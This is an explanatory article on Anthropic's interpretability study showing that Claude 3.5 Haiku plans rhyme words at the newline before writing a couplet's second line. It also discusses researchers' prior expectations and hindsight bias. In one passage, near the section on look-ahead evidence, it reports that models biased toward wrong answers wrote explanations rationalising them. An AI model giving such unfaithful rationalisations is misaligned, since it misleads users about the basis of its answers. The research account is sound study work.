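# Researchers' stated expectations and the discovery that a language model plans its rhymes

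## The model, the tool and the rhyming couplet

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, described how one of those models finishes a rhyming couplet. They found candidate rhyme words active inside the model before it began the second line, although they had expected it to find a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. The couplet is one of several case studies in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), all of them on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Anthropic summarised the work for general readers in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

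The case bears on a question in AI research, whether a program that writes one word at a time prepares for later words. It also bears on an older question in the philosophy of science, whether a result carries more weight because it contradicted what its finders expected.

### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and special characters such as the one that starts a new line. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The model cannot change a token once it has been added.

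Training follows the same pattern. Developers show the model a lot of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that govern its computation, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. Nothing in that objective refers to the end of the line. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) write in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* that one could therefore reasonably expect the model's internal state at each token to hold only what helps predict the next one. Such a model would have no rhyme word ready at the start of a line.

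The inference is weaker than it looks, because the right next token sometimes depends on a later one. One of the researchers gave an example in the discussion of Anthropic's post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. When asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer", and "An" is correct only if the next word starts with a vowel. Next-token training therefore rewards looking at least one word ahead.

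Another, more general route is pre-caching. The model can use at later positions in the text what it computed at earlier ones, so when training corrects an error at a late token, part of the correction changes the computation at early tokens. Rofin and colleagues distinguish this from circuit sharing, where a feature useful at one position also appears at others simply because the model applies the same weights everywhere. Either process can leave information in the model that is not needed to predict the next token.

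A year before the rhyme study, researchers had not settled how much pre-caching models do in practice. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, compared it with a "breadcrumbs" explanation, in which the features that best serve the present token happen to help later ones. They trained some models without the corrections from later tokens and measured how much worse those models did. On an artificial task that demands preparation, ordinary models reached a normalised loss below 0.1, while the models trained without those corrections scored between 0.97 and 1.26. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26. On ordinary text, small models such as GPT-2 did only slightly worse without the corrections, but the gap grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. So anyone who guessed in early 2025 that a commercial model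 improvises its rhymes had a decent argument, but the published evidence also gave some reason for caution.

### Two ways to reach a rhyme

The prompt contained a request for a rhyming couplet and the opening line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude 3.5 Haiku, set to output the most probable token at every step, continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The last word must rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after "starving" in a story about a carrot. "Rabbit" does both, and few other English words do. "Habit" rhymes, but it would be odd after "starving". A writer who doesn't think about the last word until reaching it may find that nothing both rhymes and fits.

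Lindsey and colleagues describe two strategies the model could use to write a rhyming line. Under the improvisation hypothesis, the model writes the line word by word and chooses a rhyming word only when it reaches the end. Under the planning hypothesis, the model represents candidate end words before it starts the line and uses them to choose the words that lead up to the rhyme.

Either strategy could produce this couplet, so the output alone can't show which one the model used. The difference should appear inside the model at the newline token between the two lines, the last position before the second line's first word. If the model improvises, information about sound and information about meaning should travel along parallel paths and meet at the final word, where together they make "rabbit" more likely than the alternatives. The newline might carry a record of the sound to match, but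 no particular word that shapes the line. If the model plans, features for specific words such as "rabbit" should be active at the newline and affect the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

The demanding part of the planning hypothesis is that the model uses its representations of future words. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that finding a future word in a model's internal state is not enough to show planning. If a model only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, an outside program could probably read many of the coming numbers off its internal state, even though the model isn't planning. They require the representation of a target word to cause the model to output that word at some later position, which they call forward planning, and also to output a context that suits the word, which they call backward planning. Suppose a model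 that has just read "The capital of Texas" already represents "Austin", and this representation causes it to output "Austin" two words later. This is forward planning without backward planning, because the model would have output the word in between, "is", anyway.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same pair of terms, but they also accept a whole rhyme family as the target, such as every word that rhymes with "light". That is looser than the planning hypothesis, which concerns particular words. A model could then fall between the two hypotheses by holding a rhyme sound, or even a word, from the start of the line without using it until the end, so evidence against pure improvisation is not necessarily evidence for full planning.

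### From neurons to an attribution graph

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, a network that passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a bank of artificial neurons that processes information within one position. A typical neuron responds to many unrelated things, so researchers can't simply look at which neurons are active at the newline to see whether "rabbit" is represented there.

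The team therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs using more legible parts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on method, give the construction. At layer $\ell$ the transcoder reads the model's running internal state $x^{\ell}$ and computes

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

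where JumpReLU sets to zero any value below a threshold. Each entry of $a^{\ell}$ is the activation of one feature. A feature can write to its own layer and to every later one, so the imitation of the MLP's output at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from all the features so far:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ to bring $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ close to the real output, with a penalty for having many features active at once. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active and checking which output tokens it promotes. Features often match a concept that people can name, though the labels are rough.

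Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives what the team calls the replacement model. On its own, it is an imperfect copy of the original. For an 18-layer test model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. For Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

For each prompt they study, the researchers build a local replacement model with two repairs. They add error nodes, which supply the exact difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP's. They also take the attention patterns (which positions read from which) and some scaling factors from the real model's run and hold them fixed. The repaired model gives the same output as Haiku on that prompt, but partly because of the error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

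With those pieces fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another becomes linear, and tracing is possible. The researchers pick an output word, here "rabbit", and work backwards from it. An arrow from source $s$ to target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

which is the source's activation times the strength of the connection. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold, so the researchers can divide the credit for its activity among its sources. The resulting diagram is an attribution graph. It maps which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt.

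Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and arrows that most influence the output. At the default settings, it removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so researchers sort features with similar roles by hand into groups called supernodes. In one example, the prompt calls for an acronym, and the researchers merge three features that respond to different forms of the word "digital" because only the initial D matters there. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the cases they needed. The tidy diagrams in the published papers therefore depend partly on the team's judgement about which differences to ignore.

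### Why the graph needs a check

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which can produce the right answer through the wrong steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy network whose true workings the experimenters knew. The transcoder matched the network's behaviour but rewrote a computation of several steps as a sum of single steps, which hid the real pathway. The usual penalty on active features encouraged this. Because of this risk, Lindsey and colleagues treat their graphs as a source of hypotheses about Haiku and draw no firm conclusions from them alone.

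Once the words in between are given, activity at the newline can affect the end of the line only through attention. Because the graph treats attention patterns as fixed, it shows what attention carried forward, but it also leaves out why the later position attended to the newline at all. On some prompts, the missing part is what most needs explaining. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but doesn't show how the model picked 1945 as correct.

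Whatever the transcoder failed to learn ends up in the error nodes, which makes planning easier to detect than improvisation. Active "rabbit" features at the newline would be evidence of planning, but finding none could mean either that the model improvises or that the transcoder has no feature for the planned word.

Researchers check what the graph suggests by steering, which means raising or lowering chosen features inside the real model and watching how its output changes. In a simpler case from the same study, Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin", at a probability of 98%. The graph suggests that the model got from Dallas to Austin through an intermediate step, Texas. The researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento",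 at 97%. The swap should not have had this effect if the "Texas" features had played no part in the real model's original answer.

Steering has its own weaknesses. The procedure holds features before a chosen layer at their altered values, so some of the agreement with the graph is automatic, and Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. The check is also coarse, since Ameisen and colleagues report that they usually push whole groups of features at once, and typically try several layers and use the one with the largest effect. However, the team fixed its labels and groupings before measuring what steering did, so it could not redraw the groups to suit the results. Outsiders cannot fully repeat the experiment because both Haiku and its transcoder are proprietary, and Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, notes that nobody outside Anthropic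 has checked the rhyme result end to end.

The two hypotheses predict different results if researchers use steering to suppress "rabbit" at the newline and let the model write the couplet's second line again. If the model improvises, the line should come out much as before, because no word stored at the newline was guiding it. If the model plans, the line should tend to end on another word, with different words leading up to it.

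Lindsey and colleagues had a guess about the couplet, and their result contradicted it. This can be seen as a prediction that was tested and failed, or as something the team happened to find when they examined a poem with a general-purpose tool. Researchers who explore in this way will sometimes be surprised, whether or not they have tested anything. Does a result count as a test of a hypothesis because it contradicts what the researchers expected?

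## What the researchers expected, and how firmly

Knowing what the researchers believed beforehand helps in judging whether the rhyme result tested anything. They and the journalists who interviewed them have described this several times, always saying that the team expected the model to improvise. The accounts differ on how strongly the team held this view and whether it was trying to prove it.

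### The wording of the statements

Lindsey and colleagues state the expectation most cautiously in the research paper, and they give no probability for it. They first write that "one might think" a model would improvise, since it is trained to predict the next word. A little later, they write that they themselves "initially hypothesized" that the circuit behind "rabbit" would show improvisation, with rhyme features and meaning features combining to promote the word.

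Anthropic's post for general readers describes the researchers' expectation in two ways. The section on poetry introduces it with "Our guess was". The introduction goes further, saying that the team "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead" and found that it did. If so, showing that the model improvises was the purpose of the experiment, which is more than a guess about the result.

This stronger version is hard to reconcile with the paper, where Lindsey and colleagues write that they want a microscope for looking at models with as few assumptions as possible, "rather than to test a predefined set of hypotheses". The two documents don't strictly contradict each other, since a team could have that general goal and still begin one case study hoping to demonstrate something in particular. But readers of the post alone would imagine a deliberate attempt to prove improvisation, while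 readers of the paper alone would imagine people tracing a graph with a rough idea of what they'd find.

On the forum LessWrong, a reader quoted the sentence about setting out to show that the model didn't plan, and found it "shocking" that the team had thought it didn't. A team member replied that they hadn't really doubted that models plan ahead in general. They had been considering several explanations, while allowing for others that nobody had thought of, and planning a rhyme was not "obviously the best one" before they saw the evidence.

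The reply probably came from Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors. Jermyn posted the link to Anthropic's article on LessWrong on 27 March 2025, the day it came out. The reply's writer also describes an older Anthropic project as something "we" did, and Jermyn co-wrote that project's paper, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023).

In TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, Perrigo wrote that the scientists "had expected" improvisation and were surprised by what they found. Joshua Batson, the paper's corresponding author, told MIT Technology Review in *Anthropic can now track the bizarre inner workings of a large language model* that "the planning thing in poems blew me away." He contrasted a model that knows where its line is going with one that tries to make the rhyme make sense at the last minute.

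### A guess, a working hypothesis, an aim or a degree of belief

The phrase "we expected improvisation" could describe at least four different things.

The stated expectation could be a guess, the answer someone would give if pressed. It could be a working hypothesis, adopted so that researchers know what to look for first. They might choose it because it's simple or easy to check, without thinking it is probably true. It could be an intention to demonstrate a particular result. Or it could be a degree of belief, the probability that the person would assign to improvisation and, by implication, to the alternatives.

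Anthropic's "Our guess was" indicates only a guess. The paper's "initially hypothesized" indicates a working hypothesis and perhaps also a guess. Only "had set out to show" indicates an aim, and it also implies some confidence, since people rarely try to show what they think is false. Perrigo's "had expected" could mean a guess or a belief, and it is a journalist's paraphrase. Batson's remark, which is about the reaction, suggests that Batson had not thought planning very likely, but people can also be blown away by seeing clearly what they already half suspected.

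The LessWrong reply comes closest to a degree of belief, because it compares hypotheses with one another, but it is still imprecise. Suppose one researcher gave improvisation 40%, planning 30%, and mechanisms that nobody had thought of 30%. Improvisation would be this researcher's best guess and a sensible working hypothesis, even though they thought it was more likely to be wrong than right. A colleague who gave improvisation 90% and planning 5% could also say "our guess was improvisation" and "we initially hypothesized improvisation". Only the reply helps to distinguish the two, because someone who had given planning 5% would be unlikely to describe it afterwards as not "obviously" the best hypothesis. The reply therefore suggests that the team, or at least one member, was closer to the 40% researcher.

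The reply may understate what the team expected, because its author was answering a reader who had just called the team's view shocking, and people tend to soften what they said in that situation. The post may overstate it, because the story is better if scientists set out to prove one thing and find the opposite. The paper's acknowledgements credit Anthropic's communications team with supporting the public communication of the work, so whoever traced the couplet may not have written the sentence about setting out to show something. However, the reply did not withdraw that sentence, and a co-author had shared the article under their own name.

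The paper's wording is less likely to have been shaped by either pressure, and it fits everything else except possibly the aim of proving that the model improvises. Improvisation was most plausibly the team's leading guess and starting hypothesis, held with moderate confidence. The only evidence that anyone set out to prove it is one sentence in a post for general readers.

### Memory after the result

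The researchers made all of these statements at the announcement or later, after they had traced the graph, run the steering experiments and written up the planning result. In them, they cite no note, message or plan from before they looked.

In their discussion, Lindsey and colleagues ask whether the case studies revealed mechanisms that they wouldn't have guessed in advance. Their "subjective answer is yes", but they add that they "did not formally preregister hypotheses or perform a blinded comparison". To preregister is to fix the research questions and the plan of analysis before seeing any outcomes. They don't describe the blinded comparison, but one version would be to ask people who haven't seen the results to guess each mechanism, and then check how often they guess correctly. The researchers may have recorded their expectations informally, but no such record is public, so their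 answer relies on their memory of what they expected before they knew the results.

This kind of memory is prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been more predictable than it was. Nosek and colleagues, in *Preregistration revolution* (2017), distinguish prediction from postdiction, in which researchers generate a hypothesis from observations they already have. They argue that scientists respect the distinction in principle but often mistake one for the other in practice, partly because ordinary biases such as hindsight bias make the mistake hard to avoid.

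The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. Participants read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who weren't told how the war ended gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. The effect also appeared when the reported outcome was false. Participants told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome about 38%, compared with 21% among those not told an outcome. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still gave it too high a probability.

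Those participants were judging a war they had never made predictions about. A second study from the same period, by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, is closer to the rhyme case. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various events. Later they tried to recall their estimates, and for events they believed had happened, they tended to remember higher numbers than they had given.

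Because the researchers now know that the model planned the couplet, hindsight bias would lead them to remember giving planning a higher chance than they really did, and being less surprised than they were. If a researcher had given planning a 34% chance, and memory shifted that number as far as the estimates shifted for the British victory, the researcher would now remember thinking that planning was more likely than not. If a team still reports surprise despite this bias, the surprise is less likely to be invented.

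But Lindsey and colleagues also had a reason to remember surprises and describe them vividly, even if they were entirely honest, because they use their surprise as an argument for their method. If researchers can guess a mechanism in advance, they may be able to check it with simpler tools, so a tool for open-ended exploration is most useful when it finds things nobody guessed. Anthropic's post makes the same argument to a wider public, saying the approach reveals things "we wouldn't have guessed going in". The published statements don't show whether this pressure was stronger than those in the other direction.

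The LessWrong reply describes hindsight bias first-hand. It says that interpretability researchers are often surprised by a specific mechanism that seems obvious afterwards. While working on *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team found features for the word "the" in particular kinds of text. They thought these were a sign of a bug in their setup, and had to investigate for some time before they understood why the features would be useful to a model. Now the reason feels obvious. This is still a recollection, but hunting for a bug is easier to remember correctly than a probability that nobody wrote down. None of the public accounts of the rhyme study mentions a comparable episode.

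### Whose expectation it was

The paper has 27 authors, and "we initially hypothesized" covers all of them. It's unlikely that they all had the same view.

Chris Olah, a co-author who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, wrote in a comment on the results that many researchers, "including myself", had believed that predicting the next word really well requires doing a lot more than that. The "astronomer" example comes from the same comment. Olah also pointed out that the phrase "just predicting the next word" mixes a fact about how the model runs with a fact about how developers train it. Developers fine-tune commercial models with a different objective after the next-word training, so the phrase only partly describes how a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku is trained. This weakens the inference Lindsey and colleagues mention, that a model trained to predict the next word would rely on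 pure improvisation.

Olah's general view that language models look ahead when they need to is compatible with wrongly guessing that this model leaves the couplet's rhyme until last. But it would be a mistake to say that the whole team thought language models don't plan.

Outside Anthropic, opinion was divided too. Perrigo wrote that the finding went against the conventional wisdom, "in at least some quarters", that these models are merely sophisticated autocomplete. The LessWrong reader who was shocked did not share that view, and argued that language models since at least GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had produced poetry too good to write without anticipating the rhyme by at least a handful of tokens. On another forum, someone responded to Batson's remark by asking how the result was surprising at all. This person argued that, to get the best output, it obviously makes sense for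 a model to work out the whole sentence internally, emit one token, and then do the same again for the next.

These readers may have thought so for years. But they wrote their comments after learning the answer, and hindsight bias would lead people to write such comments whether or not they had a firm view beforehand. The same goes for the reasons that make planning look natural. When another LessWrong reader asked whether the mechanism was specific to poetry, the reply was a guess that models plan like this much more generally, because it's useful in so many contexts. Even before the study, for instance, a Python function could begin with an annotation stating what type of value it would return, so the writer had to know the type before writing the body.

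### An argument from 2023

At least one detailed argument for the other side predates the result, so hindsight can't have shaped it. In 2023 a writer on LessWrong looked for clear evidence that GPT-3 and GPT-4 anticipate what they will write, and found none. The writer thanked Jermyn for comments on the essay, so at least one of the paper's authors had probably come across the case for improvised rhymes long before the rhyme study.

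One of its examples is a GPT-3 poem about an angry turtle. The second-to-last line ends in "true" and the last in "with you". This looks like planning because most words that rhyme with "true", such as "hue", "stew" and "queue", would not fit after "with". The model seems to have written "with" to prepare for "you".

The essay offers another explanation. In the poetry GPT-3 learned from, a line that follows one ending in "true" often ends in "you" and tends to contain the sort of words that come before "you". GPT-3 can learn to produce such "you"-ish lines simply because they are common in that position. Each "you"-ish word makes the next one more likely, and by the end of the line "you" is the natural choice. The writer suggests that if developers had removed the second rhyme word of every pair from the training data, GPT-3 might still have followed a "true" line with a "you"-ish one, even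 though it would never have seen how such lines end.

This is a stronger form of the improvisation hypothesis than the one in which a writer reaches the end of the line and hopes that something rhymes. In the carrot couplet, it would mean that patterns in the training data lead the model to write a line about hunger and starving that "rabbit" fits, without any earlier representation of the word.

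The writer also noticed that the second word of a GPT-3 rhyme tended to fit the poem less well than the first. In a poem about an angry turtle, the model rhymed "shell", which suits the subject, with "tell", which shifts the poem from the turtle's anger to the difficulty of explaining it. A poet who chose rhymes in pairs would look for two words that both suit the subject, but a model that writes the first line without planning the second is limited to words that rhyme with the one it has already used.

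The other evidence in the essay came from tasks in which a good first step depends on later ones. The writer gave GPT-4 three functions, which square a number, add 2 and multiply by 3, and asked it to combine them to turn 4 into 50. The solution is to square, then multiply, then add. In the task's notation, the function applied last is written first, so the model has to know the whole order before it writes anything. GPT-4 gave a combination that produces 196, though it could work out that value when asked directly. It also reliably failed to unscramble "broke he saw the" into "he broke the saw", because it tended to use "saw" as a verb and then had no good way to place the remaining words.

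These failures are decent evidence about those tasks but weaker evidence about rhyme, as the writer partly recognised. A model might fail to anticipate whole calculations and still be able to choose one word in advance. The writer called poetry a special case because the need to rhyme narrows the options so much that thinking ahead becomes both manageable and useful. The writer also doubted that anyone could write really good poetry by improvising in this way, but wasn't sure that language models wrote really good poetry. So even the person who made the most developed public case for improvisation was tentative about couplets.

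### Evidence on look-ahead before March 2025

Earlier research was no more decisive. Lindsey and colleagues describe the previous evidence of planning in language models as "relatively limited", and some of the clearest results they cite come from networks that play games. Jenner and colleagues found that a chess-playing network represents good future moves and that these representations affect its current move. Other groups found that networks can learn to plan in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. It isn't obvious how far these results apply to language, because a move's value in chess or Sokoban depends on what comes later, whereas most words in ordinary text are fairly easy to choose from what came before.

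A few studies of language models had positive results. One group showed that it is sometimes possible to read a model's future predictions from its internal state at earlier tokens, and to change them by intervening there. Another found that the newlines between paragraphs carry information about the topic of later paragraphs. In retrospect this resembles the rhyme result, because the information sits on the same kind of token, but a topic is much less specific than a word. A model that has just read several paragraphs on a subject can represent the likely topic of the next one without preparing any particular sentence. By contrast, Wu, Morris and Levine found little sign of deliberate preparation in small models and tentative signs of more in larger ones.

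Maar and colleagues also cite evidence from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues biased models towards wrong answers and found that the models frequently wrote explanations rationalising those answers. Maar and colleagues argue that the model must already be considering the suggested answer before it writes the explanation. This kind of looking ahead is easier than the kind the couplet requires, because the prompt in those experiments pushes the model towards a particular answer. In the carrot prompt, only the carrot and the sound of "grab it" suggest "rabbit", so the model has to come up with the target itself.

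People who disagreed about whether language models "plan" often meant different things by the word. *Axes of planning in LLMs*, a partial literature review on LessWrong, separates several questions, including whether the model writes its plan in the text or keeps it in its internal activity, and whether it settles the whole plan once or reconsiders it at every step. A researcher in early 2025 could accept that chess networks look ahead, that newlines carry information about topics and that models rationalise answers they already favour, and still expect Haiku to choose its rhymes only at the end of the line.

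## What they found before the second line began

Lindsey and colleagues computed the attribution graph backwards from "rabbit". They expected the model to combine rhyme and meaning at the end of the line, but they found important parts of the circuit on the newline token, which the model processes before writing any of the second line.

### From "it" to "rabbit"

The path begins with features active over "it", the last word of the opening line. They activate a group of features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et". This group activates features for specific words that could end the next line, such as "rabbit" and "habit", and these candidate features are active on the newline. They increase the activation of "say rabbit" features at the position where the model computes the last word, which raise the probability of "rabbit" in the output.

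A rhyme on the last syllable alone would also allow "limit" or "visit", which are poor matches for "grab it". The full graph contains further groups for the earlier sounds in a word, including one for words with the "ab" of "grab". These groups may be why both candidates match the whole of "grab it". Emmanuel Ameisen, one of the paper's core authors, discussed the graph in *The Utility of Interpretability*, a Latent Space podcast interview. Ameisen said the team had looked at a number of poems and seen features for many properties a poet might care about, such as whether a word contains a "b" or has many consonants. Ameisen hadn't expected to see so many features for the sound of words.

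Ameisen considered the label "say habit" fairly clear, because the next word is always "habit" in the example passages where that feature is active.

Lindsey and colleagues also found a feature in the circuit that makes the rhyming token "rabbit" less likely and the fragments "ra" and "bit" more likely. It is in the model's late layers and is active just before "rabbit". They have seen similar features on other prompts and suspect that these help regulate the model's confidence, but they aren't sure.

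The presence of "habit" matters to their interpretation. They argue that the model isn't simply predicting its own future output, because it represents more than one possible ending and because pushing it towards one or the other changes what it writes. The first reason is weak on its own. A model could hold a forecast of its last word that plays no part in producing it, just as a weather forecast can give chances for both rain and sun without causing either. The case for planning therefore depends on what happens to the line when researchers change the candidate words.

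### Suppressing the planned word

In the first set of steering experiments, the researchers changed features at the newline and measured the effect on the probability of the last token. They suppressed the features for planned words and the rhyme sound, and also injected other planned words and rhyme sounds. These changes strongly affected which word ended the line.

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". Ameisen said that when they suppressed both words, it ended in "crabbit", and conceded that this was not a great rhyme. Perrigo reported that when they suppressed the feature for the rhyme sound, the line ended in "jaguar". That ending still makes sense, since a jaguar can starve, but it doesn't rhyme.

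The "jaguar" result fits either hypothesis. A model that improvises still needs the rhyme sound when it reaches the end of the second line, and it could retrieve that sound from the newline. Removing the sound there would spoil the rhyme whether or not the model had planned a word.

The "habit" result is more informative because the researchers suppressed only the features for "rabbit" and left those for the rhyme sound alone. An improvising model would still have had the rhyme sound and the poem's topic, which would be enough to choose "rabbit" at the end of the line.

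The team usually suppresses a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, not just to zero, and this pushes the model away from the concept. If the push carried through to the end of the line, it could make "rabbit" less likely even in a model that had no plan. The experiments on position and on the words before the rhyme help rule this out.

"Crabbit" is harder to interpret. With both known candidates suppressed, the model still produced an ending with the right sound. It may have had a third candidate at the newline, or it may have worked out an ending from the sound when it reached the end of the line, as the improvisation hypothesis describes. A model that plans its rhymes could still improvise one when the plan is missing.

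### Steering at one token after another

Next, the researchers steered at one token after another, pushing the "rabbit" and "habit" features down and a "green" feature up, and measured the probability of a different last word. The "green" feature came from another poem, where it had the same planning role. It is active over the word "green" in a variety of contexts, including misspellings. Steering had an effect only at the newline.

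The "rabbit" and "habit" planning features are active only on the newline, so there was little to suppress anywhere else. But the researchers also added "green", which they could do at any token. If steering simply forced a word into the output, adding "green" later in the line, closer to the word it was meant to change, should have worked at least as well. It worked only at the position where the graph showed the plan, which suggests that the model looks up its planned word there.

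Lindsey and colleagues have seen models keep important information on newlines and punctuation in other tasks too. In their study of harmful requests, features for such requests are often active on the newlines between the user's message and the model's reply. They also cite earlier work which found that attention heads that help determine sentiment often relied on information stored at commas, and that information about a news headline's date was stored at the full stop after it. So the plan's position was less strange than its timing. The position also doesn't seem peculiar to Haiku. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a different tool on the later Claude Opus 4.6 and found a plan for "rabbit" on the same newline. They could steer it to other endings, such as "mouse", about half the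 time.

### The words before the rhyme

A model could store "rabbit" at the newline, write most of the line without using it, and retrieve it for the last word. In Hanna and Ameisen's terms, this would be forward planning without backward planning, and it would not satisfy the planning hypothesis.

Lindsey and colleagues computed a second graph from "like", the fourth word of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It contains the same "rabbit" features on the newline. They promote a group of comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". A comparison is a convenient way to get from a man's hunger to a rabbit, and "like" begins the comparison three words before the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose a different transition that suited "habit".

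This change makes sense if the model was using "like" to prepare for "rabbit". A lingering push against "rabbit" could lower the chance of that word at the end of the line, but it is hard to see why it would make the model avoid "like" several words earlier.

The researchers then repeated their interventions and let the model write the whole second line again. The original couplet came from taking the most probable token at each step, which always gives the same line. Here they drew 500 samples for each experiment and used them to estimate how often the line ended in each word. For a word with true probability $p$, an estimate from 500 samples has a standard error of

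$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{500}}$$

which is never more than about 2.2 percentage points, so sampling noise is a minor worry in these experiments. The model restructured its line to reach a final word that matched the intervention. As Anthropic describes the results, suppressing "rabbit" produced a new line that ended sensibly in "habit", while injecting "green" produced a line that made sense and ended in "green" but no longer rhymed.

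When steered toward "green", the model lost the rhyme, even though the prompt still contained "grab it" and still asked for a rhyming couplet. The team had expected the model to make sure of the rhyme at the end of the line, and a check of that kind should have worked against "green". Perhaps the model does little checking once it has a planned word, or perhaps the steering was strong enough to override a check that normally works. In another case study in the same paper, the researchers had to apply synonym features at six times their natural activation to make the model give a synonym instead of an antonym.

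The "habit" result is better evidence of what the model normally does than the "green" result, because the researchers got it by suppressing "rabbit", a word the model had represented without any help. Injecting "green" shows that a word placed at the newline can direct the whole line, but the researchers put that word there themselves.

### Twenty-five more poems

These experiments all used one couplet. To test whether the effect was more general, Lindsey and colleagues took a random sample of 25 poems and injected "rabbit" and "green" as planned words. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

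One poem opened with "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and the model's own second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". When the researchers injected "green", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Ameisen pointed out that it could not simply have swapped the last word, because "illuminating the peaceful green" makes no sense. Instead it wrote a new line in which "meadow" and "verdant" both prepare for "green". When they injected "rabbit", the model wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", keeping only the first two words of its original line.

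Since 70% of 25 poems is not a whole number, the researchers probably counted each poem twice, once for each injected word. The 70% would then mean 35 successes in 50 cases. If those cases were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 56% to 81%, but each poem appears twice, so the real uncertainty could be somewhat larger. Still, hardly any of these poems would have ended in "rabbit" or "green" without the injection, so even 56% would be a large effect.

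The researchers may also have been generous about what counted as a success. One of their examples of success is a poem about rain in which the "rabbit" injection produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare", which names a similar animal but doesn't use the injected word. If the 70% includes other near misses, the rate for the exact word is lower. The example also suggests that the "rabbit" feature partly represents the animal as well as the word. The difference matters for rhyme, since "hare" doesn't rhyme with "grab it". Features for the sound may normally keep the model to the right word, but the rhyme in the rain poem didn't call for "rabbit", because the previous line ended in "fall".

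Other successes read badly. In a poem about a bot named Claude, the model wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", which ends with the injected word, though the word doesn't suit the line.

### Poems with no visible plan

Lindsey and colleagues report in a footnote that they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may not have captured features for the planned words in the other poems, or that the model may not always plan.

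If the transcoder caused every gap, Haiku may plan all its rhymes. If it caused none of them, the improvisation hypothesis could be right for half of the poems, and the carrot couplet happened to come from the other half. The transcoder may also have caused only some of the gaps, and the graphs can't show how many.

The moon poem is evidence against a simple version of the idea that the model plans only when rhymes are scarce, as they are for "grab it", and improvises when they are plentiful. "Light" has dozens of easy rhymes, yet Ameisen described the model as having a stored plan for "night", which the team suppressed when it added "green".

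That detail also affects how far the 70% applies. According to Ameisen, the team found where the model stored its plan in the random poems, suppressed that plan and added another word. The team could do this only in poems where it had found a plan. If it did so in all 25, the sample came from the half of poems with visible plans, and the 70% doesn't measure how the model would respond in the rest. If the sample included poems without visible plans, the result would suggest that the model can use a word stored at the newline even when researchers can't see one there. Separate success rates for the two groups would be useful.

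### The expected circuit and the observed one

Anthropic's post describes the circuit that the team expected in enough detail to compare it with the one the team found.

| | Under the improvisation hypothesis | In the carrot couplet |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model arrives at "rabbit" | At the end of the line | On the newline, as one of at least two candidates |
| What the newline contains | At most the sound to match | Features for the sound and for specific words |
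| What leads to the word "like" | The text so far, with no end word in view | Comparison features that the "rabbit" features promote |
| What happens at the last word | Rhyme features and meaning features together favour "rabbit" | The stored candidates activate "say rabbit" features |

The team was most clearly wrong about timing. Haiku had "rabbit" available before the first word of the line, six words earlier than they had guessed. They were therefore also wrong about location, since the model was still at the newline. They had also wrongly expected the model to write the middle of the line without a planned final word.

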